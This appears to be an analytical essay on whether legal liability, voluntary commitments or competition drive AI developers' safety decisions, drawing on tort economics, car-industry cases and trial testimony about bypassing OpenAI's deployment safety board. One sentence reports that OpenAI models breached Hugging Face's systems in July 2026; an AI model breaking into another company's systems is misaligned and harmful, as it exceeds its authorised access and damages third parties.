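# Whether legal defensibility or stated safety commitments drive AI developers' safety decisions

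## The question and how evidence could answer it

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, largely decide for themselves how much to test a new model, which safeguards to add and when to release it. Lawsuits, regulators and a small but growing body of statutes can influence those decisions, as can the safety promises the companies have published since 2023. It is an empirical question whether the law or these promises determine what a developer does when a safety measure costs money, takes time or weakens its market position, and how often commercial pressure outweighs both.

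Suppose a developer has a new model ready for release. The company has said publicly that an internal safety board will review every major model before release, though no law requires this. The review would take three weeks, and a competitor is about to launch. The managers have several things to weigh. Legal exposure is the penalties, damages, court orders and legal costs that the company can expect from a course of action, such as skipping the review. Legal defensibility is how well the decision and the record of it would stand up before a court or regulator. A stated commitment is a public promise about safety that the law does not require the company to make, such as the promise to review every major model. An ethical reason is a concern for the people the model might hurt, which would matter to the managers even if nobody could penalise them and they had promised nothing.

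A legally defensible decision is not always safe. A company can do well in court because it documented a test thoroughly, even if the test missed the real hazard. Another company can make a sound engineering judgment but look reckless two years later because it wrote nothing down. Keeping a promise does not guarantee safety either, if the promised review is weak.

### Where legal exposure comes from

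Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable injury to others. In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Ramakrishnan concludes that it is the only form of tort liability (civil liability for wrongful injury) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Courts can apply it without an AI statute, so a developer could still be liable for skipping a review that no law demands. The threat of liability is limited, though. A plaintiff who proves that the developer should have tested more must also prove that more testing would have prevented the injury, for instance because the developer would then have held the model back. Negligence law also does little about purely economic or emotional harm. And a company can lose no more than it owns, so once damages are large enough to bankrupt it, a bigger disaster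 does not increase its exposure.

Product liability makes sellers of a defective product liable for the injuries it causes, in some versions even without proof of carelessness. It is unsettled whether the doctrine applies to AI models because, according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Even if courts ruled that software is a product, the doctrine applies to commercial sale and distribution, so it would not cover harm a model does while a company is using it only internally, or after someone has stolen its weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model).

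A deception claim under consumer-protection law is about whether a company's public statements, including safety promises, misled people, rather than whether its products injured them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring one. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the FTC might punish companies that break a pledge leading developers made at the White House in September 2026, because the promises are public. A deception claim needs a promise definite enough to be false, so a regulator could more easily challenge a statement that a board reviews every major model before release than a statement that a company takes safety seriously.

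AI-specific statutes are the newest source of legal exposure, and their coverage is still patchy. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, by the lawyer Tam, describes the law as of November 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has adopted narrower rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Several bills in Congress would add mandatory audits, evaluations before release and ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law by then.

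### What the companies have promised

Leading developers made their first joint pledge in 2023, in an agreement with the Biden administration. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight undertakings, including internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or misbehave) for major public releases, protection of unreleased weights, and public reports that describe the safety evaluations. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the company's current best. The companies also intended the promises to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026), Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledge, says its drafters recognised in 2023 that voluntary pledges would not be enough.

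In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a second, more demanding set of commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) presents them, and further organisations had signed up by February 2025. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), names 16 original signatories. Each undertook to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. The promise is strong on its face, but the signatories themselves assess whether the remaining risk is low enough, and the text allows their approaches to "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly.

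A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, summarised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to such harm, and it needs safeguards during development as well. A developer can tighten or loosen its own framework without outside permission. In August 2026, OpenAI was revising its framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds first outlined in it, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI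 described the revision as part of a wider tightening of standards.

The September 2026 pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, focuses more on checking than on thresholds. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, it calls for companies to have internal controls, a team that tests whether the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee that oversees the audit reports. The accord sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. David Robinson, who had recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026).

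### How promises and records become evidence

Legal defensibility and safety commitments overlap more than their definitions suggest. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent consider what others in the industry do and give weight to a breach of safety standards or custom, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that once a practice AI developers have promised becomes common and experts generally endorse it, a plaintiff can use it as the measure of reasonable care. If most developers hold a safety review before release, for example, a plaintiff could argue that a developer that skipped it was negligent. A company that cares only about legal exposure therefore has some reason to keep its promises, but also a reason to promise little.

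Internal documents can help either side in a lawsuit. During discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, a plaintiff may obtain emails in which engineers asked for more time. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that, under established product-liability principles, internal safety reports and risk analyses are admissible to prove what a company knew or could have foreseen. If a test finds a danger and the company releases the model anyway, the test can support a claim for punitive damages. Test records can also help the defence. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over an underage user's suicide, OpenAI answered that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing and cited its published safety scorecard. Ramakrishnan quotes that answer and adds that in every comparable case he found, the developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that the behaviour was impossible to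 predict.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, so a memo asking counsel whether the company may skip a review will normally stay secret. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, and a bad test result does not become privileged because someone copied it to a lawyer. But a company that discusses its hardest safety decisions mainly with counsel will leave little public record of them, especially where legal reasoning mattered most. Anyone who infers motives from court exhibits has to allow for this gap.

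### Which cases can separate the drivers

Much of the developer conduct that seems relevant doesn't help answer the question, because the law and the developer's stated commitments recommend the same thing. The grid sorts safety measures by whether the law, the commitments, both, or neither require them, with examples from American law.

| | The company has promised the measure | The company has not promised the measure |
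|---|---|---|
| **Law requires it** | Both favour doing it, so compliance does not reveal which one worked. Example: a large developer publishes a safety framework in California. | Only law favours doing it. Example: whistleblower protection in Connecticut, which the 2023 and 2024 pledges do not mention. |
| **Law does not require it** | Only the promise favours doing it. Example: a company holds back a model that exceeds its own risk threshold. | Neither favours doing it. Example: outside red-teaming of a model weaker than the company's best. |

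Only cases in the top-right and bottom-left cells can distinguish the two drivers. The opening example belongs in the bottom-left cell. If the company waits the three weeks, it may be doing so because of its promise. This test is imperfect because breaking a public promise can itself invite a deception claim. The evidence is clearer when the promise was too vague to sue over or outsiders were unlikely to learn of the breach. In the top-right cell, a company might have adopted the measure without the law, so it is useful to compare its conduct before and after the law took effect. Voluntary care in the bottom-right cell may equally come from an ethical reason or a customer's demand.

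Competition and revenue are the third driver, and they can defeat the other two together. A company will carry out a safety measure when

L + C > D

where L is the legal exposure that the measure removes, C is the weight that managers give to their promise and to the people at risk, and D is the profit and market position that the measure costs. Suppose the three-week review would cost $50 million in lost business and remove $10 million of expected liability. If the managers go ahead with it, C was worth more than $40 million to them. If they skip it, C was worth less than that, which is a long way from showing that it was zero. D can also be negative, when large customers insist on a reviewed model. The review then reveals nothing about law or conscience.

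Wildeford describes competition between AI developers as a prisoner's dilemma: all of them would be better off if they all took care, but each can gain speed and market share by cutting corners while the others are careful. OpenAI has made a similar point. In December 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, it called for shared capability thresholds that no developer could cross without first proving it had safeguards, so that cautious companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. It also cited its own pause in training that September as a step it had taken despite competitive losses. This account should be treated with caution because OpenAI is describing its own restraint to support rules that would also bind its rivals.

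### What each explanation predicts

Timing is the most visible clue. If legal exposure drives safety decisions, changes should cluster around complaints, regulators' letters and the dates on which statutes take effect. If commitments do, changes should follow the triggers in those commitments, such as a model reaching a capability threshold, whether or not anyone has sued. If competition does, safety reviews should shrink when a rival is about to launch and recover when the company has a comfortable lead. Accidents make this test unreliable because they can create all three pressures at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports stronger safeguards since July 2026, when OpenAI models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach created legal exposure, put OpenAI's promises in doubt and gave customers a reason to worry.

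The wording of a company's promises also offers evidence. A company that writes them mainly to defend itself in court should prefer noncommittal verbs, reserve the right to judge its own compliance, and cut back its promises when a new law penalizes false ones. A company that means to bind itself should specify the safeguard, what triggers it and who is responsible, so that outsiders can detect a breach. If competitive pressure shapes the promises, they should contain escape clauses that depend on what rivals do. Wording alone is weak evidence, because a careful lawyer will hedge a sincere promise too.

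Another test is who can veto a release. If legal defensibility drives decisions, the general counsel's view should settle hard cases. Ramakrishnan attributes that influence to the fact that, under a negligence rule, counsel can tell the leadership that following best practice on testing offers some protection from ruinous liability. If safety commitments drive decisions, a safety board should be able to stop a release even after the lawyers have cleared it. If revenue does, the chief executive or the head of product should be able to overrule both. Published procedures do not always make clear who has the final decision. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use, and from there to public release, but writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group. What happens under pressure can also differ from the formal procedure.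 One reason to check is a former OpenAI executive's sworn account, reported by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, of a claim that lawyers had cleared a model to bypass the safety board.

The explanations differ most about what a company would do when no outsider is watching, such as when it uses a model only internally. A company with a sincere commitment to safety should be just as careful in that case. One driven by commercial pressure should drop any safety measures customers cannot see. One worried about lawsuits should take care in proportion to the chance of discovery, and it may also investigate less, because plaintiffs can use test results as evidence. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious defect of using liability to govern AI, especially because no regulator yet pushes AI companies to investigate as strongly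 as regulators do in other hazardous industries.

Researchers have to infer motives from conduct and records, because none of this evidence shows them directly. Testimony and internal documents show which reasons people gave, and scorecards show whether companies did what they promised. Decisions that required a sacrifice show what a company would give up, and before-and-after comparisons show when its conduct changed. Surveys show what employees believe drives the work. Experiments can isolate the effect of a rule or an ethics lesson, though usually on people with far less at stake than the head of an AI company.

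## What theory predicts, with evidence from older industries

Economists who study accident law usually start by assuming that a company cares only about money, so it takes a precaution when the precaution costs less than the liability it avoids. Real managers' motives are more complicated, but the assumption provides a baseline for estimating how much safety the threat of lawsuits would produce on its own and how much would have to come from promises or conscience.

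### The liability model

The standard test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × H

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and H is the harm it would do. (Lawyers usually write the formula as B < PL, with L for the loss.) For a precaution that makes an accident less likely without ruling it out, P is the reduction in probability.

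Suppose a safeguard would cost an AI developer $20 million and cut the chance of a $1 billion harm from 5% to 1%. It would save society an expected 0.04 × $1 billion = $40 million, twice its cost, so the developer would be negligent to leave it out. If victims always sued, won and collected in full, the developer would bear that $40 million and would install the safeguard out of self-interest.

Now suppose victims would win only 30% of the time. The safeguard saves the developer 0.3 × $40 million = $12 million in expected damages, and a company that minimises its legal cost skips it. With L at $12 million and D at $20 million, L + C > D holds only if C exceeds $8 million. A public promise to install the safeguard changes the decision only if breaking it would cost the company more than $8 million on top of the expected damages, for instance in lost customers or departing staff.

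Liability alone would be enough if victims won at least half the time. Courts could also raise damages. An increase of two-thirds would make the safeguard worth its cost to the company, and multiplying damages by 3.3 would make the company bear the full $40 million. This is the main economic argument for punitive damages. Viscusi (2015) applies the same reasoning to regulators' fines in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, saying they should be higher when a company might be able to hide its conduct.

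Insolvency, hard-to-prove causation and delay all reduce the $12 million. The table shows the effect of each of three assumptions: the developer has only $400 million that a court could reach; victims win 10% of the time instead of 30% because they struggle to prove that the missing safeguard caused their injury; or the company would pay six years later and discounts future costs at 10% a year.

| Assumption | Expected damages the safeguard avoids | What breaking a promise must cost to tip the choice |
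|---|---|---|
| Victims win 30% of the time | $12.0 million | $8.0 million |
| Company can pay only $400 million | $4.8 million | $15.2 million |
| Victims win 10% of the time | $4.0 million | $16.0 million |
| Payment comes six years later | $6.8 million | $13.2 million |
| All three problems together | $0.9 million | $19.1 million |

The largest AI developers could pay a $1 billion judgment, so insolvency matters to them mainly for much bigger disasters. The nuclear industry has faced the risk of liabilities larger than its companies could pay since the 1950s. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American reactor operators' liability at the most insurance the industry can buy. The arrangement gets money to victims quickly, but the cap doesn't limit the damage an accident could do.

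Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. Liability has the advantage when companies know more about the danger than the authorities do. Regulation has the advantage when companies could not pay for all the harm or might never be sued. The fourth factor is administrative cost. AI developers know their models best, which favors liability, but the worst accidents could cause more harm than developers could pay for and be hard to trace to them, which favors regulation.

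Shavell concluded in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) that using regulation and liability together is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and some injurers escape suit or cannot pay. In the worked example, suppose a regulator also fines companies $10 million for omitting the safeguard, whether or not anyone gets hurt, and catches 90% of those that omit it. The expected fine is $9 million. Added to the $12 million in expected damages, it brings the expected cost of omitting the safeguard to $21 million, which justifies a $20 million safeguard that neither the fine nor the damages would justify alone.

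### When a promise binds its maker

A developer can promise the safeguard at almost no cost, but when it has to pay the $20 million, it would save $8 million by breaking its word. Whether it does so depends partly on its chance of getting caught. If outsiders have a one-in-five chance of discovering the breach, discovery has to cost the company $40 million to deter it. A promise to publish test results is therefore more credible than a promise about how employees use an unreleased model, because anyone can see whether the results have appeared.

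A company that can revise a promise can avoid the full penalty for breaking it. If amending its safety framework would lose a developer only $1 million through bad publicity, while breaching it would bring an $8 million penalty, the developer will amend it first. A notice period or a requirement for outside consent would make amending harder. Wildeford points out that companies can currently withdraw from voluntary commitments for any reason and with few immediate repercussions. His example is Google, which responded to employee protests in 2018 by pledging not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then dropped the pledge in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

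The cost of keeping the promise also depends on whether it binds competitors. Suppose $12 million of the safeguard's $20 million cost is business that would go to less careful rivals. If those rivals had to install the same safeguard, the developer's cost would fall to $8 million, and the $12 million in expected damages would justify it. A company could therefore sincerely support a law requiring the safeguard across the industry while refusing to install it alone. A joint pledge helps less than a law because each signatory still has to guess whether the others will keep it.

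### How a voluntary practice becomes the standard of care

Courts may judge reasonable care by common practice, so a promise by some companies can raise the legal exposure of others that never made it. Wildeford describes a typical path in which one company's internal policy leads to joint pledges, then industry best practice, and sometimes binding rules. Aviation followed this path when airlines adopted technical standards through their trade associations, and these standards later formed the basis of federal regulation.

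In the worked example, victims would be more likely to win once most developers used the safeguard. If their chance of winning rises from 30% to 55%, the safeguard avoids $22 million in expected damages and the company installs it.

Lax customs don't fully protect an industry from liability. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 decision, also by Learned Hand, that faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver on board, even though tugboats commonly went without one. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. They conclude that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, could carry weight in court without a new statute. But this check on lax customs depends on judges and juries being willing to find a whole industry careless. It is also slow, because a new safeguard isn't yet customary.

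### Where ethics and legal duty part

In the worked example, skipping the safeguard causes $40 million of expected harm to other people, of which the company expects to pay $12 million. A manager who cares about the victims counts the full $40 million, while one who asks counsel what the company would owe counts only $12 million. The gap is wider for harms that negligence law barely covers, such as widespread emotional distress, so a decision can be lawful and harmful yet carry very little legal risk.

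American corporate law does not require managers to make the narrower calculation, though they sometimes say they owe it to their shareholders. Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders duties of care and loyalty, but under the business judgment rule courts presume that directors made an informed decision in good faith and honestly believed it served the company. A shareholder who sued over the $20 million safeguard would almost certainly lose, since the board could say it was protecting the company's reputation. The rule equally protects a board that considers the safeguard and rejects it.

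This freedom has limits. Directors may not knowingly have the company break the law, even if the profit would exceed the fine. They must also make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of an ice cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. A board that receives regular safety reports and then accepts the risk is in a much stronger position, so this duty encourages monitoring more than caution.

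Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's commercial arm. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. They can therefore count the missing $28 million openly, which makes it easier to choose safety. But the law does little to compel that choice, because victims cannot sue to enforce the balancing duty. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can, and courts defer to directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest.

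### The penalty on knowledge

The developer in the worked example already knew how dangerous its product was. Usually a company has to commission a study to find out, and plaintiffs may later obtain that study in discovery. Suppose the victims' chance of winning at trial would double from 30% to 60% if the company had known about the hazard and gone ahead anyway. The expected damages the safeguard would avoid would then rise from $12 million to $24 million, so the company would rather spend $20 million on the safeguard. If it expects bad news, it therefore has a financial reason not to commission the study, which would cost it at least $20 million, while ignorance leaves it with $12 million in expected damages.

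The result would change if the company expected a reassuring answer or thought a jury would reward it for checking. The second possibility has some support. Kierans and colleagues cite nuclear security research by Decker and Rauhut, in which judges, attorneys and insurers agreed that thorough governance records can significantly reduce an operator's liability. But that is expert opinion about what courts would do, and the best-known verdicts, from the car industry, suggest the opposite.

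In 1972, a car hit a stationary Ford Pinto from behind on a California freeway. The Pinto caught fire, killing its driver and severely injuring her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. A jury later awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the court reduced to $3.5 million. In the popular version of the story, Ford decided against an $11 repair to each car because it had calculated that compensating burn victims would be cheaper. More than two decades after the trial, MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* still described Ford as having rejected an $11 alteration on benefit-cost grounds.

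Ford did make the calculation, but it concerned fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, according to Viscusi, who draws on the legal scholar Gary Schwartz's 1991 article *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. Viscusi says Ford prepared it in anticipation of a proposed federal regulation. Ford estimated that the design change would cost $137.5 million and bring $49.6 million in benefits. At $11 a vehicle, that cost implies 12.5 million vehicles, several times the number of Pintos Ford ever built. Lawyers nevertheless used the document to portray Ford as callous. Retellings also exaggerated the death toll. WardsAuto, a trade publication that had repeated the legend itself, later reported Schwartz's finding that deaths from rear-end Pinto explosions did not run into the thousands.

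Ford is still open to criticism after this correction. Critics also accused it of rushing the Pinto to market and ignoring its own tests of the car's rear end, as Epstein recounts in an article on the company's criminal trial in Indiana, which ended in acquittal. The rollover study valued each burn death at $200,000, a figure Viscusi traces to typical court awards. Such awards mainly replace a family's lost income and leave out most of what people would pay to avoid dying.

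General Motors made the same mistake in a 1973 memo by the engineer Edward Ivey. He also valued a death at $200,000, and concluded that preventing fuel-fed fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. Plaintiffs later argued that GM could have moved the fuel tank to a safer position for $8.59, which is more than Ivey's estimate of the benefit. Viscusi recalculated the benefit using $7 million per life, a figure economists had derived from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs, and got $77 per car. GM, which measured harm by what courts would make it pay, had rejected a change worth about nine times its cost. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury that had heard about the memo awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu.

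These verdicts can't show whether jurors were punishing the low value placed on life, the decision to sell the car or the calculation itself. Viscusi tried to separate these explanations in two experiments with almost 700 people eligible for jury service. Everyone read about a carmaker that had decided against a different electrical system, which would have cost $40 million ($400 per vehicle) and prevented ten expected deaths. Groups read different accounts of how the company had reached its decision. Each participant then said whether to award punitive damages and, if so, how much.

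| What participants read about the company's analysis | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| It did no risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| It valued each death at $800,000, the compensation paid in court | Unchanged | $3.5 million |
| It valued each death at $3 million, the federal safety regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer did an analysis, but the company never used it | 89% | $3 million |
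| It explained how similar analyses had improved other safety features | 76% | $1 million |

Most participants wanted to punish the company even if it had analysed nothing, so the analysis mainly affected the size of the award. The most careful company fared worst. Viscusi suggests that its $3 million figure served as an anchor, which participants felt the award had to exceed to send a message. The explanation in the last row appeared to help, but with about 100 people in the group, the difference between 76% and 85% could easily be due to chance. Participants also read a short summary on their own, while real jurors hear both sides argue and then deliberate together. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that a sample of state judges made fewer such errors about risk than jurors did. An AI developer that expects to defend itself before a judge or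 regulator may therefore have less to fear from its own studies than one that expects a jury.

GM's later conduct is consistent with having learned to avoid incriminating records. GM told staff in an internal memo not to use words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety" in reports. In 2007 the company estimated that recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch would cost $100 million, but it did not begin the recall until 2014. Viscusi found no mention of any safety study of the switch in GM's own 315-page investigation of the delay. He regards fear of litigation as a reasonable explanation but acknowledges that nobody has established the link. Reluctance to spend money would explain the delay equally well, especially as the maximum fine for failing to report the defect was $35 million, about a third of the estimated cost of the recall.

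GM's decision was poor even on a narrow calculation. At the Department of Transportation's value of $9.1 million per death, the 13 deaths GM initially acknowledged come to $118 million, more than the recall would have cost. By January 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation fund had certified 50 death claims, which come to $455 million. The liability model assumes that companies at least protect their own long-term interests, but GM, whose 2014 recalls cost it $4.1 billion, arguably did not.

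### How lawyers shape the record

Cybersecurity offers more direct evidence that legal risk changes what companies write down. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who work out how hackers broke in. Companies often call a lawyer first after an attack, and the lawyer then hires and directs the investigators, partly so that attorney-client privilege will cover their findings.

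A 2020 ruling made that protection look unreliable. After hackers stole the data of 100 million Capital One customers, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report on the breach from the security firm Mandiant. A federal court ordered Capital One to give the report to the people suing it, because it found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons. Many lawyers responded by making sure no report was written. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged a final written report, and about half usually told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

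The lawyers worried most about written recommendations. One lawyer described an investigator who suggests nine improvements to a client that makes only three. If one of the other six would have stopped the next attack, the list becomes evidence of negligence. Investigators answered that clients cannot absorb complicated advice by ear, and one said he was not going to read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block. Without a document, technical staff also find it harder to persuade management to pay for repairs, and the advice may be lost when the employee who heard it leaves. The worst findings were the least likely to be written down, although others could have learned the most from those cases.

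The interviews give less support to the idea that companies stop looking for weaknesses. Most interviewees thought that legal risk could in theory deter security testing before an attack but rarely did, because preventing an intrusion matters far more than avoiding an embarrassing document. Some lawyers did tone down test results or leave them in draft. Schwarcz and colleagues did not interview companies' own general counsel, and interviews cannot establish how common a practice is across an industry. Still, their findings suggest that AI developers will keep testing models, because they need the results to build and sell them, but that lawyers will have more say over who sees the results and how plainly staff record them. This prediction is weaker for tests with no commercial use, which a company can drop with little harm to its business. Plaintiffs accuse Meta of ending research on its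 users because of similar legal concerns.

Two proposed reforms would make it less legally risky for companies to look for safety problems, without excusing companies that don't fix them. Viscusi would bar plaintiffs from introducing a sound risk analysis that found a safety measure not worth its cost, but would not protect a company that ignored an analysis favouring the measure. Schwarcz and colleagues would keep cyberattack investigations confidential whether or not a lawyer runs them, and in exchange require companies to disclose specific evidence about the attack.

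### Symbolic compliance

Companies can also improve their legal position by adopting policies and creating offices that make them look safe. This is a form of symbolic compliance, in which an organisation appears to follow a rule while its practices stay much the same. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the idea by studying how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she used a national survey of 346 organisations to trace how employers created equal-opportunity offices and anti-discrimination rules as visible signs of compliance.

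Judges came to accept those signs as evidence. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues, 2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges became more likely over that period to infer fair treatment from the presence of such structures, without examining whether they worked. They deferred most when the plaintiff had little power and when the case depended on something they could not observe directly. Both conditions could easily arise in a suit against an AI developer, where an individual user may have to show that a safety team's evaluations were too weak.

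The worked example shows how symbolic compliance can crowd out real safeguards. Without the safeguard, the 5% chance of a $1 billion harm creates $15 million in expected damages if victims win 30% of the time. Suppose the company spends $2 million on a safety office with no power, and the office impresses judges enough to halve the victims' chance of winning. Expected damages fall by $7.5 million, but the danger stays the same. The genuine safeguard is now even less attractive because it would reduce expected damages by only $6 million instead of $12 million. An office set up for show can still do some good if its staff take the job seriously, but a plaintiff or researcher who wants to know whether it matters has to look for decisions it changed.

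### Why some companies do more than the law requires

Many companies do more than the law requires, though the theory above may suggest that they do the legal minimum at best. *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003) examines 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia, Washington State and Georgia. Most had gone beyond their legal obligations in several ways. The paper attributes the large improvements of the previous three decades, and the narrowing gap between the best and worst mills, to tighter regulation and growing political pressure.

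Regulation did not explain the remaining differences. Some mills did better because local communities and environmental groups pushed them harder, a pressure the researchers called the "social license" to operate. Managers' own attitudes to the environment also mattered. Economic pressure limited how much any mill would spend beyond what the law required. In the terms of the inequality, C was well above zero, but D still limited its effect. AI developers may face less local pressure, because a model's users cannot inspect its safety tests the way a mill's neighbours can see and smell its pollution. The study covered only 14 mills in one industry, so it shows how these pressures combine better than it measures their relative strength.

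*General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), by the same team, examines how far fear of punishment explains good behaviour. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan surveyed 233 American companies about severe environmental penalties imposed on others in their industry. Only 42% could identify the leading case the researchers had in mind, but 89% could recall some enforcement action against another company, and 63% said they had taken compliance-related steps after hearing of one. Most were already complying for other reasons. The researchers concluded that news of a penalty mainly reminded companies to check their existing procedures and reassured them that obeying the law was not foolish. The answers are self-reported, and companies have reason to present themselves as law-abiding. But if the finding is right, penalties can support voluntary care even among companies that do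 not expect to be punished, because careless rivals become less likely to profit at their expense.

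## Testimony and internal records from AI companies

Some of the most detailed public evidence of how OpenAI decides to release a model comes from a lawsuit over its corporate structure. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in 2024, claiming they had betrayed its charitable mission. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) describes hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes that became evidence, including Brockman's diaries. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk's lawyers used testimony from Altman's former colleagues to attack his credibility. Some of that testimony was about how he had handled safety reviews.

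### OpenAI's deployment safety board

OpenAI and its investor Microsoft set up a deployment safety board to review new models before release. In a video deposition that jurors watched in May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, described an apparent attempt to bypass the board. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the board's review. *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk* (Ratnam, 2026) reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and that his account did not match Altman's. She sent the model to the board. Harrison Dupré writes that when a lawyer asked Murati whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said "no".

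No law required this review, so the episode is a fair test of how much OpenAI's own procedure constrained its decisions. Murati testified that Altman told her the lawyers had approved skipping it. That claim would have been pointless unless people at OpenAI accepted legal clearance as a good enough reason to skip a safety review. But the lawyers apparently had not given clearance, so this isn't evidence that legal caution drove the decision. If Murati is right, Altman cited legal approval he didn't have, presumably to release the model sooner. He may instead have misunderstood something Kwon told him. Murati's "no" was her opinion of Altman's honesty, and her testimony gives Kwon's version second-hand.

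The procedure worked in the end because an executive doubted what the chief executive had told her and was senior enough to check it. A more junior employee might have accepted it.

Murati now runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, which is a reason to treat her criticism of Altman with some care. But she testified under penalty of perjury, and parts of her evidence helped him. She believed Altman had misled her about a safety review, but she thought that losing him would be worse. She said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to explain more fully why they had dismissed him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She feared that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

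Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati. According to Piedmont Exedra, he asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released the model without any safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a nonprofit's board could not accept this, even if the model proved safe. Murati's evidence supports the claim that Altman made a false statement better than the claim that there was no review, since she said the model did go to the safety board. Schizer was giving an opinion about good governance based on Molo's assumptions, and he estimated that Musk's side had paid him between $300,000 and $375,000 by then.

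The trial also covered Microsoft's 2022 release of an early version of GPT-4 in India, as a test in its Bing search engine, before the deployment safety board had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disclosed this in The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first told the newspaper that the tests had not used GPT-4. After publication, it confirmed that some had, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. OpenAI's directors did not hear about the release from management. Journalist Keach Hagey wrote in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an OpenAI employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

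The reversal makes the breach hard to dispute. Responsibility for it is less clear, because Microsoft ran the tests and had its own reasons to release a new search engine quickly. A review that two companies have agreed to fails if either is impatient enough to skip it, and the directors might never have learned that Microsoft had done so without the employee in the hallway.

### The directors and their veto

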